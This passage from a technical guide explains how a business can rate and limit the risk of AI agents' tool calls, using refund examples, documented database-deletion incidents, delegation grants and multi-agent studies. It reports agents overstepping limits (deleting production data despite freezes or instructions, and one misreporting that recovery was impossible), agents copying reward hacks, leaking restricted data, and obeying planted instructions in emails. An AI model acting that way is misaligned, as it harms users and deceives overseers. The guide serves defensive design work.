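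The delay reduces *u*. The shop holds each refund in a queue for a day before paying it, and the assumption in the table is that staff who read the queue catch three-quarters of the wrong ones. Customers wait a day longer, but Stripe says a refund already takes about five to ten business days to appear on a statement. If nobody reads the queue, the delay does not reduce *u*.

With the delay in place, staff can undo a call to `issue_refund` for $60 in time, so the shop could reasonably move the call from tier 3 to tier 2.

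### Documented damage

Several agents have destroyed real data, and in each case a property of the tool should have put the call in a high tier.

In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin had put the system under a freeze to prevent changes. The agent told Lemkin that it couldn't undo the deletion. But The Stack noted that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covers databases, and *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* says Replit recovered the data. An agent's opinion is therefore a poor source for *u*. The property to catch here was the agent's account permissions, because the freeze was only an instruction and the agent could still write to the live database.

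A comparable accident hit PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, in April 2026. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it encountered a credential problem. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway that held the production database. According to Chandler (2026), *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless asked. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* adds that the backups were on the same volume and that Railway's programming interface required no confirmation. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

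Abdelwahab gives Railway's own account of the incident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token on the user's computer that covered everything in the user's Railway account. Anyone who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard could undo it within 48 hours, but the same deletion through the programming interface took effect at once. Railway later recovered all the data. The token's permissions were far too broad, but reversibility is what separates this case from Replit's. The same deletion deserved a lower tier through the dashboard than through the programming interface, so a company should rate an action by the route the agent will use, not by its name.

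In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups saved only part of the data (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*). The tool's tier should have reflected its blast radius, meaning how much damage a mistake could do, since the same command on a test copy would have affected nobody. Anthropic's incident log records that one of the company's agents attempted migrations on a production database, which carried the same danger.

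In another example from Anthropic's log, a user made a vague request to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a pattern that matched the old ones and deleted them all with one command, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The relevant properties are reversibility and blast radius, because one command could remove many branches from a server that other people use.

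In the other example, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though the job could have belonged to someone else. The agent's account should have had permission to cancel only the user's own jobs, so that a wrong guess could not delete a colleague's.

An agent can delete important files even during a small task, such as renumbering pages, that requires no permission to delete anything. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (2026) reports that the agent deleted a year of lecture notes as well as the syllabus.

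### How often agents take irreversible actions

The best available figure for how common such actions are comes from Anthropic's study of February 2026, which randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through its API. Claude read each call with its system prompt and conversation history, then judged how risky it was, how independently the agent was working and whether the action could be undone. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way.

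The study covers only one provider's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and action tools have become more common since late 2024. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and long coding sessions count heavily because each file edit is a separate call. Claude rated each call in isolation, so it could miss harm that builds up over a session. It also couldn't tell real actions from tests, and several of the riskiest groups looked like security evaluations. Anthropic found that Claude often recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true share of calls with a person involved is probably below 73%.

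Judging from a call's text whether its action can be undone is also less reliable than testing the undo. Claude might reasonably assume that a deleted file has a backup when it doesn't.

The 0.8% can't be compared directly with the 21% of tools that are irreversible in Waghmare and Sufi's registry. Anthropic counted calls, while the registry lists each tool once, and an agent may read fifty files for every message it sends. The two also used different definitions.

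A small share of calls can cause most of the harm. Suppose eight of 1,000 calls are irreversible and 1% of each kind are wrong. If a reversible mistake costs $1 to fix and an irreversible one costs $1,000, the expected loss is about $10 from the 992 reversible calls and $80 from the eight irreversible ones, so 0.8% of the calls account for 89% of the loss. With equal error rates, those eight calls account for more than half the loss whenever an irreversible mistake costs over 124 times as much as a reversible one (992 ÷ 8). For the shop, the irreversible mistake could be a wrong $60 refund, and the reversible one a wrong note that takes 48 cents of staff time to correct.

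These figures are illustrative, but the ratio is why the shop should focus most of its effort on a few kinds of call. For the same reason, an average over all calls, such as an overall error rate, is a poor measure of safety.

### Redesigns that lower a tier

The shop can often change a tool so that its mistakes become cheaper, which lowers the tier without making the model any better.

The shop's simplest redesign is to replace `send_email` with a tool that only saves a draft. This lowers the call from tier 3 to tier 2 and leaves the sending to staff. The draft has to be stored where it won't be lost. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into web pages, closed the tabs and tried to recover the text. In Chromium, Firefox and Safari, unsaved text in a rich-text editor, the kind many webmail pages use, was gone even after they restored the tab. An agent that writes replies in a browser could lose an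 hour of work by closing a page.

Soft deletion marks data as deleted but keeps it for a while. After the PocketOS accident, Railway extended its 48-hour soft-deletion period to deletions made through its API and began delaying the deletion of backups. The period has to be longer than staff need to notice a deletion. If an agent deletes a volume on Friday evening, the 48 hours end on Sunday evening, before anyone is back at work. The agent also must not have permission to permanently delete the data before the period ends.

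A preview shows what a call would do before it runs. Railway's staged changes collect an agent's edits into a list that a person can review before any of them take effect. A preview of the branch deletion would have listed branches on the remote server, and the user could have seen the misunderstanding at once. The runtime should then delete exactly the branches on that list, because running the pattern again might also delete a branch that a colleague created in the meantime.

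Spending caps limit the size of a mistake but don't make it easier to undo. Similar caps work for actions that don't involve money. The shop could limit `send_email` to one recipient per call and thirty emails an hour. The limit has to be in the tool's code or the service behind it, where the agent can't change it.

When an action can't be undone, a later one can sometimes offset it, as a new charge offsets a mistaken refund. *POLAR* (2026) traces the use of these compensating actions in LLM agents to the Saga pattern, which the database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. The pattern splits a long job into steps, each with its own compensating action. If one step fails, the software compensates for the earlier steps in reverse order. For example, if the shop's agent reserved a replacement, cancelled the old delivery and then failed to book a courier, the runtime would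 reinstate the delivery and then release the stock. The SagaLLM system plans the compensating actions when it creates the workflow. Another system, STRATUS, has an undo agent that keeps a list of completed actions and undoes them in reverse order.

Compensating for an action later does not undo all of its effects. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was without the money for a time. For example, the extra charge could put a customer over their card's limit and stop them from buying a train ticket, which a later refund would not fix.

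### Where undoing fails

Restoring an old copy can destroy work that other people did after the mistake. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and someone else then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the other person's change every time. A three-way merge compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

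The same thing happened in a database, where an agent created a table, someone added a row to it, and deleting the table also removed the row. The database then looked as it had before the agent started, so a test that only compared it with the starting state would have passed.

The shop could make this mistake with `update_address`. Suppose the agent saves a wrong address on Monday and the customer adds a new phone number on Tuesday. If staff restore the whole record from a copy made before the agent's change, they lose the phone number. They should restore only the address, and only if the record still contains the address the agent wrote.

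A documented undo may work only in some situations. Waghmare and Sufi tested the standard command for undoing a commit in Git, a version control system. It worked in ordinary cases but lost track of a merge in progress. If a colleague had made a later commit, the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The shop should therefore test each undo with later changes in place before it lowers a tool's tier.

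Rewinding the agent doesn't undo its actions either. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), a runtime can always cut the agent's context back to an earlier point but can restore the outside world only in part. If the shop's runtime restored a conversation to the moment before a refund, the money would still be gone, and the agent, with no record of the payment, might issue the refund again. ACRFence, one system that Waghmare and Sufi discuss, keeps a separate record of irreversible effects to restrict what a restored agent may repeat. An idempotency key gives the shop similar protection for refunds, as long as the runtime stores the key outside the conversation and reuses it within the payment service's time limit.

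## Rating tools that call other agents

The shop can limit the damage from `issue_refund` with a cap, a delay and an idempotency key because it knows what the tool's code does. `refund_agent` is harder to rate because the effect of a call depends on which tools a second model calls.

### Why an agent tool has no fixed risk

Suppose the support agent calls `refund_agent` with the task "sort out order 1182":

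1. The runtime starts the second agent and gives it the task as text. Nothing outside the runtime has changed yet.
2. The second model reads the task and requests a tool call. It might check the parcel's status, refund $60 or refund $5,000.
3. The runtime carries out the request and returns the result. The model can then request another call, so steps 2 and 3 may repeat many times.
4. The second agent finishes, and the support agent receives its answer.

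Any change to the shop's money or records happens at step 3, through a tool that has its own rating. Without any tools, the second agent could only return text. If the shop gave it a tool that deletes orders, a call to `refund_agent` could destroy the order history, even though `refund_agent` would have the same name, description and argument. An agent tool therefore needs a new rating whenever the second agent's tools change.

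In *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, sub-agents inherit the manager's tools for the task unless their configuration overrides this. A developer who gives the manager a new tool may therefore also give it to every sub-agent.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader version of this point. It treats security as a relation between an action and its context, including who authorized it and why, so the same command to delete a file can be routine cleanup or sabotage.

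### An agent's reach

An agent's reach is everything it can cause, directly or through other agents. It consists of the agent's own permissions together with the reach of every agent it can call:

reach(A) = permissions(A) ∪ reach(B₁) ∪ reach(B₂) ∪ …

B₁, B₂ and so on are the agents that A can call, and ∪ combines the sets. An agent's permissions are the calls it can make without anyone's approval. If the runtime holds every refund above $500 for staff to approve, a $5,000 refund is outside the reach of `refund_agent`.

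If two agents can call each other, each one's reach depends on the other's. The shop can still work out an agent's reach by starting from that agent, following every link to other agents, and collecting their permissions until it finds no new agents.

Suppose the shop divides its support work among three agents (an illustrative design):

| Agent | Its own tools | Agent it can call | Its reach |
|---|---|---|---|
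| Manager | `search_orders`, `read_inbox` | `refund_agent` | All four tools |
| `refund_agent` | `issue_refund` | `notice_agent` | `issue_refund`, `send_email` |
| `notice_agent` | `send_email` | None | `send_email` |

The manager can in effect pay out money, because it can call `refund_agent`. It can also trigger emails to customers through an agent two steps away. Someone who looked only at the manager's own tools might consider it fairly safe, because those tools only read data.

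A tool that calls another agent belongs in at least as high a tier as the riskiest tool that agent can use. Suppose the shop put `refund_agent` in tier 2 while a $60 refund stayed in tier 3. An agent that had to meet the tier 3 controls to call `issue_refund` could avoid them by asking `refund_agent` to make the same refund.

The right tier can be higher still, because one task can lead to many calls. If the code of `issue_refund` limits refunds to $500 per customer per day, no single refund is above tier 3. But given a task such as "refund everyone whose parcel was late", `refund_agent` could refund more than ten customers, which puts it in tier 4 of the shop's table.

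The shop also has to judge combinations of tools across all three agents, since data can pass from one agent to another in the text of a task. No single agent has every part of the lethal trifecta among its own tools, so anyone who checked the agents one at a time would miss the risk of a leak. For example, the manager could mention another customer's address when it delegates a refund, `refund_agent` could repeat it to `notice_agent`, and the address could end up in an email.

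Combining data from several sources can be a problem even if nothing leaves the company. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that combines a calendar, locations, emails and contacts. It may infer a relationship that none of these sources would disclose on its own.

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, measured both effects in simulated companies, using ten models for each. In one simulation, an assistant could pass questions to a specialist agent that had access to restricted records. In 70 of 90 runs, restricted information reached a person who had no right to it, and the rate for individual models ranged from 11% to 100%. The specialist could have asked what the person was allowed to see, but it never did. In the 30 runs about staff records, the agents never revealed anyone's pay, but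 they revealed performance ratings in 21.

In another simulation, five service agents dealt with one customer's successive complaints. Each agent could pay compensation up to its own limit, and a company-wide cap applied to the total. The payments exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs. The agents could look up earlier payments, but they did so less often when the researchers put them under more pressure to perform. The shop would have the same weakness if it gave another agent a store-credit tool with a separate $500 limit. A customer could then receive $1,000 in a day without either tool exceeding its limit.

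Ma and colleagues designed these companies to expose such failures, so the rates don't predict how often the failures occur in real companies. But they show that the overall limit can fail even when every individual limit holds. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) argues that authority should never accumulate as agents delegate, but finds that no widely deployed authorization system fully ensures this.

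### The confused deputy

Programs could misuse their authority on someone else's behalf long before language models existed. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, which rented out computer time. Its customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. The company also wanted usage statistics recorded in a directory called SYSX, so it gave the compiler permission to write to files there.

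The same directory held the company's billing records, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. A customer learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy explained that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the customer and the company. It should have used the customer's authority to write the debugging output and the company's to write the statistics, but it had no way to specify which it was using. Checking for the name (SYSX)BILL would not have solved the problem, because SYSX held other sensitive files and some users could have good reason to write there.

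Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, states the problem formally. Let Priv(X) be the set of things that X is allowed to do, and let (o, r) be an operation o on a resource r. A confused deputy occurs when a user U and a deputy D meet four conditions:

| Condition | Hardy's compiler | The shop |
|---|---|---|
| (o, r) ∉ Priv(U) | The customer may not write to the billing file | The manager may not pay refunds |
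| (o, r) ∈ Priv(D) | The compiler may write to it | `refund_agent` may pay them |
| U sends D a request | The customer names the file | The manager delegates a case |
| D performs (o, r) as a consequence | The compiler overwrites the file | `refund_agent` pays |

Gallo allows Priv(U) to include operations that U may cause without performing them itself. Without this allowance, the last column would make every refund a confused deputy problem, even if the customer deserved the money. Suppose the shop lets the manager request up to $500 on the order it is handling. A $60 refund on that order then fails the first condition, so there is no confused deputy. A $5,000 refund, or one on someone else's order, meets all four conditions. The shop therefore has to decide what the manager may request, as well as what it may do itself.

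Surapani and colleagues show how the problem can arise among agents:

1. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, which requires only reading.
2. One of the messages contains text from an outsider that asks for a payment.
3. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent and leaves out that the original task was read-only.
4. The sub-agent requests the payment with a valid credential, and the payment service carries it out.

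The payment service can confirm that the finance agent is allowed to pay, but not that the user asked only for a summary.

The compiler followed fixed code, so someone could in principle have inspected every place where it wrote a file. An agent's choices, however, depend on its prompt and can differ between runs. Anthropic explains that a sub-agent receives the manager's instruction as if a user had written it.

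### Limits lost when a task is restated

A manager agent usually rewords a task when passing it to a sub-agent, and the rewording can make a condition no longer binding. Suppose staff tell the manager to refund order 1182 only after the courier confirms that the parcel is lost. If the manager writes "refund order 1182, courier confirmation to follow", the message still mentions the confirmation, but the refund no longer depends on it.

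*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 1,296 runs on invented office tasks. In each run, a reviewer model correctly identified a step required before an action, such as a security approval before a document could leave the company. The system then produced a handover note, and an executor model chose an action based on the note, without seeing the full policy.

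| How the note treated the condition | Condition lost its force | Executor took a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Copied it in full | 0% | 0% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarized it over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Put a plan or deadline ahead of it | 65.3% | 29.2% |

The researchers repaired 64 damaged notes by restoring the instruction to stop, which approval was missing, who could give it, and what to do in the meantime. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 0%. In a related test, adding only the label instructing the executor to stop also reduced them to 0%, but naming only the missing approval left them at 73.4%. The manager's message should therefore include the instruction "do not pay until the courier confirms", not just mention the courier.

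The executors were told to treat the note as authoritative and not to stop for a mere caveat, which probably raised the failure rates. When Sun and colleagues instead told them to check for visible authorization, forbidden actions fell to 1.6% with the same damaged notes.

A user's limit can also reach one part of a system but not another. In a test from *MasDrift* (2026), a user asked for an audit of personal data in a support queue and wanted a draft for review before anyone outside was told. The chief agent passed this limit to two supervisors. One stopped at the draft, but the other delegated to two workers without mentioning the limit, and both sent the record out.

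Ma and colleagues found a similar loss of meaning in a simulated sales team. In 38 of 150 runs, the final email to the customer misstated whether a discount had been approved or even submitted for approval. The decision's status most often first changed in a field in the customer database. A company should therefore check the records its agents fill in as well as their messages to one another.

A limit that exists only in the manager's prompt should not lower the tier of `refund_agent`, because the manager may not pass it on to the agent that issues the refund. A limit in the code of `issue_refund` applies no matter how the manager words the task.

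### Losing the record of who asked

Delegation can also hide who requested an action. Surapani and colleagues describe a sub-agent that calls a tool with a credential identifying the software but not the user. The tool can identify the program calling it, but can't apply the user's limits.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists several ways to lose this link. Agents may share an account, an agent may serve many people without recording who each task was for, or the company may never have linked its agents to responsible staff.

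Losing the record of what led to an action makes mistakes harder to correct. Suppose one misleading email causes fifty wrong refunds, and staff discover one of them. If every refund carries the identifier of the email and session that led to it, staff can find the other 49 with a single search. If the payment log shows only the account of `refund_agent`, they may have to go through all 8,000 refunds for the month. By the time they finish, more of the customers may have spent the money. This delay raises *u* in the formula for expected loss, the share of the harm that staff can no longer recover.

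Even a complete record doesn't always show who was at fault because, as Reid and colleagues point out, harm can emerge from many steps that were each reasonable. If five agents each pay an allowed amount but together exceed a cap, the failure can't be traced to any single payment, so someone has to be responsible for the total.

### Many calls from one request

Even a small risk per call adds up when one request leads to many calls. If each call has a chance *p* of causing harm and the calls are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* calls causes harm is

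1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The shop could easily make about that many calls in one session. If the manager delegates eight refund cases and the sub-agent makes 12 calls for each, the total is 96. Over 1,000 calls, the chance rises to about 63%.

A single agent that made 100 calls would run the same risk. Delegation makes the risk easier to overlook, because a person who approves one call to `refund_agent` may never see the calls it makes.

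The number of calls can also grow quickly. The agents in *MS-Eval* have a tool that starts sub-agents in parallel, one for each item on a list. If the shop's manager used such a tool on 200 orders and each sub-agent made a dozen calls, one request would lead to 2,400 calls.

Poor communication between agents can add further risk. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a sub-agent that could not open a World Bank page because the site did not allow robots. The sub-agent did not report this, so the manager kept requesting the same information and the sub-agent kept failing for the same reason. Such repeated requests waste time in research and can cause a refund to be paid twice. To prevent double payment, the manager's runtime should create the idempotency key before it delegates and pass on the same key with each repeated request.

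The 9.5% figure assumes that the calls fail independently, but sub-agents that receive the same faulty instruction may all make the same mistake. In the extreme case, there is a 0.1% chance that all 100 calls cause harm, and otherwise none does. Both cases average 0.1 harmful calls per session. For the shop, independent failures mean about one wrong refund every ten sessions, while the extreme case means a hundred wrong refunds at once in one session out of every thousand. A hundred wrong refunds at once are harder for the shop to absorb, which is a reason to limit the total that one delegated task can pay out.

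Using several models does not make the errors independent either. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong.

### Sub-agents that outlive their manager

Reid and colleagues warn that sub-agents may keep working unsupervised after the manager agent that launched them has ended.

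Suppose staff shut down the manager after noticing that it has misunderstood a returns policy. If 20 sub-agents are still running and each has five $60 refunds left to pay, the shop loses another $6,000 after staff thought they had stopped the problem. A sub-agent may also act on a request that is no longer valid. For example, the customer may have since found the parcel and emailed to say so, but the manager that would have read the email has been shut down.

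Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down a manager should also shut down its sub-agents, with time limits and a cap on the number of running agents in case that fails. The shop should test the shutdown while several sub-agents are working. Until then, it should rate `refund_agent` as if every task, once started, will run to the end.

### Leaks and forged approvals

Dividing work among agents can reduce leaks in the final answer but increase them elsewhere. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) ran 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, which gave 4,979 usable runs. It counted a leak whenever sensitive data appeared somewhere the task did not require it.

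| Where the data appeared | Share of runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final answer from a single agent | 43.2% |
| Final answer from several agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Memory shared by agents | 46.7% |
| Any of these three places in a multi-agent system | 68.9% |

In one audited healthcare system, a scheduling agent gave the user an appointment confirmation, but it also sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent that only had to verify something. Someone who checked only the final answer would have found nothing wrong.

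Most of the leaks behind the 68.9% figure were in messages between agents in the same system, so the figure doesn't measure how often outsiders saw the data. A single agent sends no such messages, so only the final answers can be compared fairly. Internal leaks still matter because the data can end up in logs or reach an agent that sends it out. All five models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may share less.

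An agent with more authority can also be endangered by accepting a false approval from one with less. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, built a system in which a validator agent reviewed each task before an executor carried it out. They then replaced the validator with a compromised routine that approved everything. Without a further check, the executor carried out all 24 unsafe tasks in the set of 60.

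They then required the executor to verify a signed approval and to check the action against a separate policy. The executor carried out none of the unsafe tasks, although the validator still approved them all. A signature proves who approved an action, but not that the action is allowed. When the attacker had the signing key, the signature check alone stopped none of the unsafe tasks, while the policy check alone stopped all of them.

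The policy happened to be right about all 60 tasks, so the experiment shows that such a check can enforce a good policy, but not that a company will write one. Forged approvals can also do harm by making a cautious agent block safe tasks. In a second test, the researchers put a false approval in a document, and the real validator let no unsafe tasks through but blocked about half of the safe ones.

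### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents can also copy bad behavior from one another without any attacker. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. The agents solved programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code failed. An agent could pass the test only by tailoring its code to it, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

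When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' earlier code, with labels showing whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests two reasons: an accepted cheat looks like permission, and even a rejected one shows agents how to pass the test. A system that blocks a bad action should therefore also keep it out of the records that other agents read.

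Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to study how far one cheat could spread. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share of cheaters was 12% instead of 30%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

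The results depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the percentages may not apply to refunds. But the shop could create similar conditions by letting its refund agents consult past cases marked "approved". If one of those refunds broke the rules, other agents might take it as a precedent. Choosing which cases go into that record can therefore affect many customers, so it deserves a higher tier than saving an ordinary note.

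### When separate agents reduce risk

Dividing tools among several agents can still reduce risk. An agent with only a few tools can do less damage if it makes a mistake or obeys a planted instruction. It also works with less text and less private data, which may be why the multi-agent systems in *AgentLeak* leaked less in their final answers than single agents did.

Splitting one agent into three reduces the reach of the sub-agents, but not the manager's reach if the manager can still cause all the same actions by delegating. In the three-agent shop, an injection that hijacked `notice_agent` could send a bad email but could not pay a refund. The shop's design is still backwards, because the manager has the largest reach and also reads the strangers' emails.

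A better design gives `read_inbox` to a separate agent that passes on only fixed fields, such as the order number. If that agent returned a free-form summary instead, the summary might include a planted instruction, and the separation would give much less protection.

Using a fresh agent can also make cheating less likely to carry over from one problem to the next. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem had no such example. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

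These benefits depend on limits that the agents can't change or ignore. Safin and colleagues' executor was safe because a policy check outside the model blocked the unsafe actions, while the separate validator failed completely. Ma and colleagues fixed their specialist system by passing the requester's permissions with each task. In all 20 runs after the fix, the agents answered the request and no restricted information reached the wrong person.

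A sub-agent's own permission settings may not always apply. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that when the main agent runs in one of the more permissive modes, including auto mode, its mode overrides the sub-agent's. A developer who wants a reviewer that only reads should therefore limit its list of allowed tools to read-only ones.

A separate reviewer is also less independent than it looks if the agent or person it reviews can sway it. Ma and colleagues had agents investigate an incident in which someone wrongly blamed a supplier. The agents repeated the false claim in 1.7% of runs when it came from an intern and in 20% when it came from a vice-president with power over them. In the vice-president's case, they also opened fewer of the records that would have shown the claim was wrong.

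Separating agents also reduces accuracy somewhat. *Lost in Delegation* found that manager agents sometimes reject correct answers. In one case, a sub-agent correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the manager decided that the year was 2022. A business that splits up its agents should check that they still solve customers' problems, since a manager that rejects good answers will delegate the same work again.

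Some tasks don't need a second agent. Reid and colleagues advise companies to consider first whether a fixed workflow would be enough. If every refund requires the same steps, such as checking the courier's record, comparing the amount with the order and paying up to the cap, ordinary code can carry them out. `refund_agent` then becomes an action tool, and the shop can find the tool's worst case by reading the code.

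## Limiting the authority passed to another agent

If refunds need more judgment than a fixed workflow allows, the shop can keep `refund_agent` and limit what it can do in each delegated task. The shop has to set this limit in the task's permissions, because the manager may reword or drop any condition it writes in the message.

### Three designs for a sub-agent's permissions

A sub-agent can have its own standing permissions, inherit the manager's, or receive a grant, which is a set of permissions made for one task. The table shows what `refund_agent` could do under each design after the manager delegates a $60 refund on order 1182. In all three designs, the `issue_refund` code still limits refunds to $500 per customer per day.

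| Design | What `refund_agent` can do |
|---|---|
| Its own standing permissions | Refund any customer up to $500 a day, whatever the task was |
| The manager's permissions | Read any order or email, but pay nothing unless the shop also gives the manager `issue_refund` |
| A grant for this task | Pay one refund of up to $60 on order 1182 within ten minutes |

Standing permissions are the easiest to set up, and they suit a sub-agent that always does the same harmless job. For refunds, they create a confused deputy problem, because anyone who can influence the task can use the sub-agent's authority. As an illustration, an attacker with 20 customer accounts could take $10,000 in a day.

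Inheritance stops the sub-agent from doing anything the manager couldn't do, but it removes most of the benefit of having two agents. The manager would need `issue_refund` even though it reads strangers' emails, and `refund_agent` would get access to an inbox it doesn't need.

Grants take more work because software has to create one for every task and check every call against it, but they can lower the tier of the agent tool. For example, a $60 grant for one customer moves a call to `refund_agent` from tier 4 to tier 3, the same tier as a direct $60 refund.

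### What a grant contains

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) gives each grant a holder, a purpose, lists of permitted data, operations and destinations, and a depth that limits further delegation. Grants in *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) also have a lifetime and a maximum number of calls. In that paper's banking example, a grant to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. Neither system's grants include a maximum payment, so the shop would have to add one.

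Both systems use attenuation, which means narrowing permissions each time an agent passes them on. If an agent holds grant P and wants to give another agent grant C, the runtime creates C only if all of these hold:

- purpose(C) is the same as purpose(P) or a part of it;
- tools(C) ⊆ tools(P) and records(C) ⊆ records(P);
- amount(C) ≤ amount(P) and expiry(C) ≤ expiry(P);
- depth(C) < depth(P).

Since the depth falls at every step, no chain of delegation can go on forever.

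At the shop, ordinary code can create the first grant. When an email about order 1182 arrives at 1:00 pm, the code confirms that the email came from the address on the order and copies the price and the payment card from the order record. The manager has no `issue_refund` tool, so it can pass on the permission to refund but can't use it. The middle column below shows the complete grant for the $60 refund.

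| | Manager | `refund_agent` | `notice_agent` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Resolve the complaint about order 1182 | Refund order 1182 | Confirm the refund |
| Tools | `search_orders`, `issue_refund`, `send_email` | `issue_refund`, `send_email` | `send_email` |
| Records | Order 1182 and its customer | Order 1182 and its customer | The customer's email address |
| Maximum payment | $60, to the original card | $60, to the original card | None |
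| Calls | Ten, including one refund and one email | One refund and one email | One email |
| Expiry | 2:00 pm | 1:10 pm | 1:10 pm |
| Further handovers | 2 | 1 | 0 |

### A request that exceeds the grant

Suppose the customer's email contains planted instructions that persuade the manager to seek a $500 refund:

1. The manager asks the runtime to start `refund_agent` with a $500 grant. The manager's own limit is $60, so the runtime refuses to create the grant.
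2. The manager tries again with a valid $60 grant, but writes "refund $500" in the task. The runtime doesn't interpret the text, so `refund_agent` starts.
3. `refund_agent` requests a $500 refund. The runtime compares the amount with the grant, blocks the call and returns the reason.
4. `refund_agent` requests $60 instead. Every field matches, so the runtime pays the refund and records that the grant's one refund is spent.
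5. `refund_agent` requests another $60, and the runtime blocks it.

The attacker gets at most $60. But the grant doesn't establish that the customer deserves the refund, so the shop could also require the runtime to check that the courier's record shows the parcel as lost.

The shop can also revoke a grant early. In DelegateGuard, revoking one grant revokes every grant that came from it. If staff revoke the manager's grant when they shut the manager down, any of its sub-agents still running can no longer pay.

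### Why the check must be outside the model

A model that has read a planted instruction may also accept a bad reason to exceed the authority delegated to it. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) therefore propose that an agent must be unable to exceed this authority even if an attacker controls everything the model writes.

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, tested the permission check separately from the model's choice. Five small models worked through 128 scenarios with planted instructions. Hagverdiyev recorded each request a model made, then submitted it unchanged under different credentials. Between 8.9% and 37.8% of the decisions led to harmful actions with broad credentials, depending on the model, and none did with credentials limited to the task. The models were equally compromised in both cases, having chosen the same 2,054 actions outside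 their tasks.

Hagverdiyev wrote the permissions for each task by hand, so the experiment shows what correct permissions can stop but doesn't test how easily a company could write them.

A second model is a less reliable checker if nobody has stated what the agent may do. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026) tested the automatic permission checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. With users' ordinary requests, the checkers wrongly approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond the user's authorization. In reruns with explicit rules, none of the three agents proposed such an action. Stating the limits in the prompt is therefore worthwhile, as long as the runtime also enforces them.

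The runtime can enforce a grant's limits only on calls that pass through it, so an agent could bypass those limits by using a browser signed in to a payment service.

### OAuth token exchange

Companies can use OAuth for part of this. It is a widely used standard that lets a program access a person's account without their password. The program receives a token with one or more scopes, which are named permissions such as "refunds". *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) defines how a program can trade one token for another.

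If a staff member had started the refund, the exchange could work as follows:

1. `refund_agent` sends the company's authorization server a token for the staff member and a token for itself. It names the payment service and asks for the "refunds" scope.
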